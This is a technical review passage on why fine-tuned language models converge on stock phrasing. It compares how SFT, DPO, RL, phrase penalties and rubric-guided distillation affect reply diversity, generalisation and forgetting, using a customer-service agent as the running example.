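Comparing base models with tuned ones can show whether a habit comes from pretraining or from later training. The clearest example in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* is the phrase "testament to", which occurred 222 times per million words in the AI-written English text and 7 times per million in comparable human text. The phrase was rare or absent in base models but appeared in tuned models from several companies. The study suggests that companies tune their models on text written by other models, so stock phrases spread from one model to the next.

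Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a more direct case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

The evidence on grammar is less consistent. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček that compared human text in English and Czech with the output of 16 base and tuned models. Grammatical patterns depended on the combination of model, prompt and language, so there was no single set of machine patterns to correct. Earlier work by Shaib and others found that models reuse certain sequences of parts of speech. "A quick and easy solution" and "a warm and friendly welcome" share one such sequence, and a filter that bans particular words would miss this repetition.

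A model's vocabulary can become more varied while the range of meanings it expresses narrows. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Olmo 3 version that reasons before answering, while their measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An agent might therefore stop saying "I understand your frustration" but keep expressing the same idea in different words.

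Most of these measurements come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the models on sale on 1 October 2026. Several users praised the clearer prose of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while one found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denser and harder to read than its predecessors.

### Which training stage is responsible?

Researchers disagree about which training stage makes replies so alike. Liu attributes the similarity to preference training with DPO. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a small open model with published versions from before and after each stage. Liu sampled ten replies to each of 200 factual questions and grouped them into clusters using the letter-pair rule. All ten replies fell into one cluster for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

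That share counts only questions on which the replies merged completely, so it misses those on which they just became more alike, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is only five questions. The average number of clusters uses all 200 questions. It fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages lowered it by about the same amount. Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, where SFT lowered the average from 9.46 to 9.02, and DPO and RL together raised it to 9.31. This result is hard to reconcile with DPO being the general cause of more uniform replies.

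The largest loss in the paper was in Qwen3-14B, which fell from 9.26 clusters in the base model to 3.58 in the tuned one. Qwen's developers published no SFT-only version, so Liu could not tell how much of that loss came from each training stage.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the sameness starts much earlier. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of Olmo 3, and measured the similarity of the replies' embeddings, where 1 means identical. After SFT, average similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81. They describe the later increases as modest, which is reasonable for Olmo 3, but in both sizes of Tülu 3, DPO closed about a third of the remaining gap to 1. The comparison leaves out the base models because they don't reliably respond to requests, so it doesn't show how much SFT contributed to the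 similarity.

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model, along with 15 tasks, and they followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of stages. The Think version reasons before it answers, and its SFT data came from two other models. The Instruct version answers directly, and its data came from a wider range of sources. The last column of this table is for RL with checkable rewards, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right:

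| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Clusters in 10 replies | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | no such stage |
| Tülu 3 8B | Clusters in 10 replies | 9.46 | 9.02 | not tested | 9.31 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Similarity of 50 replies | not tested | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Similarity of 50 replies | not tested | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Diversity left | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
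| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Diversity left | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The two Tülu 3 rows show opposite changes after SFT. Liu used factual questions, short replies and a rule based on spelling. Fortier and colleagues used longer replies to requests that earlier researchers had chosen because models tend to answer them similarly. In Fortier and colleagues' results, word overlap rose along with embedding similarity, so the difference between measuring wording and measuring meaning can't fully explain the opposite results.

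In the Olmo 3 rows, the amount of variety DPO removes seems to depend on how much SFT has left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to their data, but the comparison is confounded because the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model, so its 62% includes some recovery from an earlier loss.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping, because it was variety among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests.

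### Does sameness begin in pretraining?

Fortier and colleagues looked for convergence in base models by prompting them for metaphors. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a wide range of things, including worms and rubber bands. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 in 76%.

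A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, but a cheerful offer of help in the text makes most of them unlikely. The model then writes what a helpful assistant would probably say, which is a narrow range of phrasing. SFT plausibly has the same effect permanently. If so, the narrow distribution already existed after pretraining, and SFT gives it to every user. This would explain how the narrowness could originate in pretraining even though Karouzos and colleagues measured large drops in diversity at SFT.

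Recent base models may already have been trained on assistant prose, though. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more text in the style of assistant replies. Convergence also depended on the examples in the prompt. Llama chose a river 82% of the time when the examples were well-known metaphors and 27% of the time when they were less conventional.

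They also tested whether SFT can create a new habit. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including some metaphors on unrelated topics, and then added a single metaphor about time. Adding a river metaphor raised the share of river metaphors from 57% to 90%, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich produced no sandwich metaphors. From this they conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

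However, the model did learn the sandwich when they repeated it five to seven times. Real SFT collections can contain a stock phrase thousands of times, as the lighthouse stories show, so the conclusion holds for single examples but probably not for stock phrases. Base models also seldom use "testament to", which suggests that models pick it up after pretraining. The evidence is consistent with shared ideas coming largely from pretraining and stock phrases largely from the data used afterwards.

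Other studies also support a large role for tuning, but they don't agree on which stage is responsible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models had to choose evenly among several options, they gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the most likely option and the others exceeded 14 on the log scale, or odds of more than a million to one. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Kirk and others in which RL from human feedback reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

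None of these experiments tested customer-service dialogue, so they are stronger evidence about sameness in general than about an agent's phrasing. Still, SFT accounts for a substantial share of the loss of diversity in every comparison here that measured it against a base model, which makes it difficult to blame RL or DPO alone.

### Typicality bias

Preference training could still make robotic phrasing worse if the people who compare replies favour familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues write the reward that a model learns from such people as

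$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Their version also has a noise term, but it depends only on the conversation, so it affects all replies equally and drops out.

The usual RL objective, which balances reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, has the optimum $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Put the biased reward into that formula. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

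$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their probabilities to a power greater than 1. This favors the more common replies even if nobody thinks they are better. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Two phrases with shares of 60% and 40% then have squares of 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. A split of 90% and 10% becomes about 99% and 1%.

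To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

### Does the argument hold?

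There is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it is less certain that this preference is a bias, because Zhang and colleagues matched the replies only on correctness. Probable text tends to be clear, well organised and grammatical, and customers have good reason to prefer these qualities. Some of the estimated $\alpha$ may therefore reflect real quality that belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$.

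The size of the effect is even less certain, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, while the test used log-probability per token. Suppose the estimated 0.57 is on the same scale as the reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used for Zephyr. If 0.57 applied to whole replies, the exponent would be 6.7, and a 60/40 split would become 94/6. If it applied per token, the bias on the whole log-probability of a 100-token reply would be only 0.0057, the exponent would be 1.057, and the split would become 61/39. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its strength.

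There is also a question about whose idea of "typical" counts. The derivation uses one reference model for two purposes, as the measure of familiarity and as the starting point for RL. In practice RL usually starts from the SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity with base models. If the two differ, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

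Training then favours phrases that are common in the base model, which are not always the ones that SFT made common. This would make the river metaphor more frequent and "testament to" less frequent, because base models rarely use the latter. Typicality bias therefore explains conventional ideas better than it explains the phrases that readers recognise as machine-written.

Preference training can reduce variety even without typicality bias. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good phrases 0.3 higher, that phrase's odds are multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20, which turns an even split into 95/5. Karouzos and colleagues and Skobelev and colleagues both cite a theoretical paper in which GX-Chen and others found that common settings of the KL-regularised objective lead to concentrated policies. Typicality bias in preference data also cannot explain the variety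 lost during SFT, before any preference training.

### If preference training causes part of the defect

Even a modest bias has awkward consequences for a developer who wants to cure robotic phrasing with the same kind of preference data. Suppose the natural opening really is better than the stock apology, by an amount $\delta$ on the reward scale. Before RL, the apology is nine times as probable. RL multiplies the odds in favour of the natural opening by

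$$e^{\delta/\beta} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

This is greater than 1 only if $\delta$ exceeds $\alpha \ln 9$, or about $2.2\,\alpha$. Below that point, RL makes the stock apology more common even though raters somewhat prefer the alternative. The threshold does not depend on the coefficient $\beta$. A stronger KL penalty makes the policy move less, but still in the wrong direction.

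The real preference against a repeated apology may well look small in the data, because a rater who compares two replies to one customer sees the apology once, when it is only a little bland. It becomes annoying with repetition, which a rater in that position doesn't experience. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the raters' taste more precisely, including their liking for familiar phrases.

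However, the alternatives usually survive training. Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for five replies with a probability for each, instead of a single reply. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting, and in one comparison it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Much robotic phrasing is therefore a reliability gap, in which the model can produce the better wording but seldom does. RL can in principle close this gap if the reward favours the better wording strongly enough. It will struggle when the odds against that wording reach a million to one, because the wording will almost never appear in a rollout to be rewarded.

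## What reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning

SFT and RL adjust the same probabilities, and on paper the two look much alike. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write their losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right] \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

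Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ stands for whoever wrote the example replies. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is a reply's reward relative to the rewards of other replies to the same conversation. The RL update is called the policy gradient, and both PPO and GRPO build on it. Unlike in SFT, the replies come from the model itself, and a bad reply has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability.

Training on the model's own replies addresses exposure bias. An agent that tends to ask for an order number three times in a row will do so in its rollouts too, and those rollouts will score badly. This works only if the rollouts are whole conversations. If developers sample only single replies to clean conversation histories, RL, like supervised fine-tuning, never trains the agent on histories that contain its own mistakes.

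The effect of negative advantages is easiest to see on a single word. Suppose the right refund period is thirty days, and at that point the agent writes "thirty" with probability 0.90, "30" with probability 0.09 and "sixty" with probability 0.01. Behind each probability is a logit, the raw number that the network computes before converting the numbers to probabilities. This table shows how hard each method pushes on the logits, if RL gives a reward of 1 for either correct form and 0 for "sixty":

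| Word | Probability | Push from an SFT example with "thirty" | Average push from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirty | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.009 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.0009 |
| sixty | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |

SFT lowers every alternative in proportion to its probability, so it pushes down the harmless "30" nine times as hard as the false "sixty". RL lowers only the false answer, but on average it pushes "sixty" down no harder than SFT does. The agent writes "sixty" in one rollout out of a hundred. That rollout produces a large correction, and the other ninety-nine have very little effect.

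The RL column also shows how training can reduce variety in phrasing. "Thirty" and "30" receive the same reward, but the update towards "thirty" is ten times as large because the agent writes it ten times as often. A KL penalty counteracts this, since the optimum of the penalised objective keeps the original probability ratio between replies with equal reward.

### Eight rollouts

For $G$ rollouts to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, GRPO gives rollout $i$ the advantage

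$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Suppose the shop's agent answers a refund question eight times, and a judge gives 1 to seven answers and 0 to the one that invents a policy. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.331$. The failure gets an advantage of $-0.875/0.331 \approx -2.65$, and each success gets $0.125/0.331 \approx +0.38$. The seven small pushes up add up to the one large push down.

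Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the whole update for a prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $k$ is the number of successes, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the successes and the failures more likely. The multiplier $\sigma$ measures how much the rollouts disagree:

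| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

When all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is silent is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, this is $0.99^8 + 0.01^8 \approx 92.3\%$, so only about 7.7% of groups contain both successes and failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that share drops to 0.8%, so the developer generates about 1,000 rollouts for each such group.

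Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took the measured success rates on 215,608 maths problems and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Larger groups help but require more rollouts. On a prompt that the model gets right half the time, 11 rollouts produce 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give on average. On a prompt that it gets right 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts, and a group of eight reaches 54%. A variant called DAPO discards silent groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which reduces the number of updates needed but not the number of rollouts. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by $\sigma$, so the lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65.

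Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores from a reward model, which almost never gives two replies exactly the same number. If seven replies score 0.71 and one scores 0.70, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. GRPO therefore gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight as the difference between a correct refund policy and an invented one. For a quality like tone, where many replies are about equally good, some of the update will be noise.

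### What there is to amplify

The same arithmetic applies to rare good behaviour. If the agent responds properly to the insulin message 1% of the time, 7.7% of groups contain a good reply. That reply gets an advantage of +2.65, and as good replies become more common, more groups contain one, so progress speeds up. If the agent responds properly one time in a million, a developer who samples eight replies to each of 300 such messages has about a 0.24% chance of seeing at least one good reply. RL can therefore act on a reliability gap, but in an availability gap it will almost certainly have no good reply to reinforce.

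Experiments show the same dependence on the starting point. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied RL to a Llama base model without any SFT. Every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers in which the scorer could find nothing to reward. They also found that RL could not fix a model that had settled on one rule after too much SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) had to give their models ten steps of SFT before RL because the base models rarely earned any reward.

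RL can still help when none of the sampled replies is good enough. If the score gives partial credit, a reply that at least asks about the missed dose can score above one that only gives the depot. RL can then make asking more common first, and perhaps reach the proper warning later. Training on other medical messages may also make the right response to the insulin message more likely before that response is ever sampled, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

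However, RL doesn't make rare situations more common in the training prompts, so developers have to add more messages that present them, as they would for SFT.

### Neighbouring methods

*DeepSeekMath* presents DPO, PPO, GRPO and fine-tuning on selected samples as versions of a single scheme. Most alternatives to RL keep some of its parts and drop others.

**SFT on corrected examples** keeps the fewest. A person or a stronger model writes the right reply to the insulin message, and ordinary SFT raises its probability. This works even if the agent would never have produced the reply, so it is the natural remedy for an availability gap. But a person or model has to write every correction, whereas RL only requires a way to recognise a good reply.

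**Fine-tuning on the best samples** has the model write many replies, keeps the highest-scoring ones and applies SFT to those. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated up to 128 replies to each maths problem and kept one correct answer. A behaviour that has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies. The rejected replies have no direct influence on training, and a reply that only just passed counts as much as an excellent one.

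**Reward-weighted fine-tuning** uses the scores themselves. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, collect conversations from an existing policy $\pi_0$ once, score them, and maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[r(x,y)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is SFT with each conversation weighted by its reward. If $u$ is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ makes $J$, plus a constant, a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward. The bound is exact only when the two policies are identical, and it loosens as training moves the model away from $\pi_0$.

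The rewards in $J$ can't be negative, which is a weakness when the aim is to correct phrasing. A reply whose only fault under the parcel rubric is a stock apology scores 5 out of 6, and training raises its probability almost as strongly as a perfect reply's. Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a version that standardises the rewards, much as GRPO does, so that below-average replies get negative weights. On question-answering datasets of 500 conversations each, they report large gains over versions of SFT and DPO.

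**DPO** has this loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\ell(y)$ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. DPO does lower the probability of bad replies, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and that of the rejected reply by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.15, and the lost probability goes to replies that nobody compared. Falling probability for preferred replies is one of the known failures of DPO that Paech and colleagues list.

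**Unlikelihood training** (Welleck et al., 2020) is an older way to add a negative signal to SFT. It adds a loss term $-\log(1 - \pi(c \mid x))$ for each unwanted token $c$. The term is 2.3 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01, so it mostly affects words that the model overuses. Li et al. soon applied the method to repetition and other faults in dialogue models. The method needs a list of unwanted tokens, and it penalises them regardless of how good the whole reply is.

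**Penalties on specific phrases** are the modern version of this approach. The crudest form bans tokens during generation. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a model may write "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", so banning the first token also removes every other word that starts with it. Their sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to where it began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. It can still allow a listed phrase if no alternative is nearly as probable, such as "tapestry" when the user has asked for an essay about tapestries.

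They also built the penalty into the model with a training method that works on one token at a time. At the point where an unwanted phrase would begin, it raises several sensible alternatives above the phrase's first token and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original logits. On Gemma 3 12B, with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Reduction in listed patterns | Effect on writing quality |
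|---|---|---|
| Backtracking sampler | 100% | Slight improvement |
| Single-token training | 83–92% | Within 1% of the original |
| DPO on the same pairs | 80–82% | Drop of 6 to 15 points |
| Token banning | not stated | Falls to 28 out of 100 with 8,000 patterns |

The sampler reduces generation speed by 69% to 96%, a large slowdown for a live support agent, which the single-token method avoids. It is a strong alternative to RL for a developer whose complaint is about a known list of phrases. However, it doesn't account for whether "I understand your frustration" suits the customer, and it doesn't correct the wrong register or a tic that isn't on the list.

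Finally, in **distillation from a rubric-prompted copy**, one copy of the model has the rubric in its prompt and another copy learns to write as if it did. The table sets all of these methods beside RL:

| Method | Source of the replies | Signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | The current model, sampled afresh throughout | A score for each reply, positive or negative after comparison | Many rollouts, each with a score |
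| SFT on corrected examples | People or a stronger model | The reply itself | Writing the corrections |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples | The model, in one or more batches | A score, used only to select | Rollouts and scores |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | A stored set of conversations | A score, used as a weight | One round of collection and scoring |
| DPO | A stored set of pairs | Which reply is better | Comparisons |
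| Unlikelihood training | Existing text or the model | A list of unwanted tokens | Little more than SFT |
| Phrase penalties | The model | A list of unwanted phrases | Slower generation or a short training run |
| Rubric-prompted distillation | The current model, one reply per prompt | The copy's probabilities for every next token | Writing rubrics, and running the copy |

### Does RL generalise better?

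Fixing failures one at a time works only if each fix carries over to messages outside the training data, so it matters whether RL generalizes to new situations better than SFT does. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Chu and colleagues, who tested both methods on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". RL and SFT started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

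On the text version of the card game, RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In text navigation, RL raised the accuracy of individual steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. RL often does better than SFT in applied work too. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently better than SFT at legal translation, and cites a medical study in which RL beat SFT by 8 percentage points on questions unlike those in training.

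A fall to 1.3% looks more like a failure to read the new instructions than a failure to learn navigation, and Lin and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They repeated the card experiment and added a condition in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scorer still applied the old one. A Llama model trained by SFT on bare answers succeeded 68% of the time in this condition, about as often as on the original task. It had learned to ignore the rule in the prompt, which never changed during training.

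Their remedy was to vary the rule in the training prompts, and to train on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the Llama success rates on the card game:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Larger numbers | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 96% | 91% | 80% | 18% |
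| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 65% | 37% |

Varied prompts fixed most of the trouble with new instructions, and reasoning fixed much of the trouble with harder problems. RL stayed ahead only with five cards. For the shop, this suggests that refund examples written for one fixed policy will teach the agent that policy without teaching it to look the policy up, and that varying the policy in the prompt is easy to try before RL.

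Hou and colleagues asked whether RL's advantage over SFT came only from using more data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, but RL had used eight rollouts per problem. SFT nearly matched RL when given as many correct answers as RL had encountered, about 39,000. It fully matched RL when the researchers also added about 98,000 incorrect answers to equal RL's total. It is surprising that incorrect answers helped, but Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain sound intermediate steps.

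The researchers attribute part of the gain to rare solution methods. A language model sorted the training answers into 138 methods, most of them uncommon, and the larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones. Models trained on those datasets then used these methods more often, and successfully, on tasks outside maths, so more data reduces this long-tail problem. To support their explanation, the researchers prove that in a very simplified model, RL learns every correct method about equally well, but SFT learns only those common enough in its data.

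Both challenges, however, relied on data from RL-trained models. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained with RL on each task. Hou and colleagues got their best result, which exceeded RL's, from a mixture in which 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model. SFT can evidently pass on what a model learned through RL, which is useful to a developer who wants to train several models from one RL run, but the results are weaker evidence that developers could have skipped RL altogether.

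The comparisons are also hard to combine. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that they differ in how carefully researchers tuned the training, in the quality of the examples and in the ability of the starting model. On this evidence, the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises is too strong as a rule about the two algorithms, but it may still fairly describe what happens with the narrow example sets that many developers have. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the results are more relevant to an agent that must apply a refund rule than to one that must sound natural.

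### Does RL forget less?

A model can lose old abilities while it learns a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, training a shop's agent to apologise less could make it worse at handling refunds. Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under RL and SFT by training a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that an unlucky choice wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained with RL had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty, while those trained with SFT had lost a good deal.

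The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, whichever training method the researchers used, and 71% in the language models. A task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one near the starting point because it can only reweight replies that the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards what the example writers did, even if that is far from the starting point.

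To find out which of RL's two distinguishing features was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions:

| | No negative signal | Negative signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies from the current model** | Reward of 1 for correct replies, 0 otherwise | GRPO |
| **Replies from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

Both methods in the top row caused little forgetting, and both in the bottom row caused more. The top-left method amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled at every step, so the protection came from the source of the replies and not from making bad replies less likely. Lai and others had attributed the protection to the negative signal. This experiment is evidence against that explanation, though it covers only one task.

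Some forms of SFT also reduce forgetting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would require the smallest change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT on samples the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting, though RL remained the most effective.

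It also found that SFT only on samples from the initial model caused severe forgetting, which is harder to reconcile with the KL explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on those samples should change the model about as little as possible. The forgetting probably occurs because repeated passes over a fixed set make the model concentrate on those particular replies and move far from the distribution they came from. If so, a developer who fine-tunes on the best samples should draw new ones often.

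The largest language model in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments had 7 billion parameters, and it controlled a simulated robot arm. They say that the behaviour of much larger models remains unknown. The finding also concerns abilities unrelated to the reward, so it offers no protection when the wrong behaviour is rewarded.

### How far cheaper methods can go

More and better SFT may be enough to fix an agent whose replies are all alike. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their four models, which had 2 to 4 billion parameters, on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a question. They again measured the ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one. Before fine-tuning, this ratio was well above 1 for three of the models.

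With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With few examples, SFT could do harm. The ratio for the one model that started close to human variety rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two models began with too little variety and two with too much, and SFT on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

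Skobelev and colleagues also prove why this should happen. If $p$ is the distribution of human replies and $q$ the model's, their collision probabilities satisfy

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The divergence on the right is exactly the part of the SFT loss that better training could remove. Suppose two replies from human agents have matching openings 20% of the time, while two from the shop's agent do so 82% of the time. The gap of 0.62 means that the model's loss on openings is at least 0.38 above the minimum, so SFT has something to correct. The bound is much weaker for whole replies. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over a hundred tokens, at which point the bound no longer limits repetition.

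The result undermines the idea that SFT inherently makes a model's outputs alike. It is consistent with the large losses of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured after SFT, because their models learned from machine-written examples. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its data, so an agent trained on many stock apologies will repeat them. The remedy therefore depends on having thousands of varied human replies, and it is much easier to apply to survey answers with a fixed list of options than to open conversation.

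When developers have a rubric but few good examples, they can put the rubric in the model's prompt instead of using it to score responses. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave without the rubric more as it does with it. The method relies on the fact that models satisfy far more of a rubric's criteria when the rubric is in the prompt. On medical questions, Qwen-2.5-7B satisfied 33% of the criteria without the rubric and 78% with it.

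They make two copies of the model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that learns. The student writes one reply $y$ to a prompt $q$. At every position $t$ in that reply, the teacher, which has the rubric $R$ in its prompt, computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot\mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

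$D$ measures the difference between two distributions, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. The student learns from its own text, as in RL, but gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. The training uses no judge.

Rezaei and colleagues compared this with GRPO on four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, graded the final results for both methods:

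| | Distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, medical | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Average gain, science | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Judge calls in training, medical | 0 | about 1.0 million |
| Judge calls in training, science | 0 | about 1.6 million |

The gains are too close to tell apart, since most of the figures come from a single run, and the researchers treat them as equal. The distilled Qwen-2.5 models also wrote much shorter replies. At their best checkpoints, the GRPO versions wrote replies 1.4 to 1.8 times as long but did not consistently score higher.

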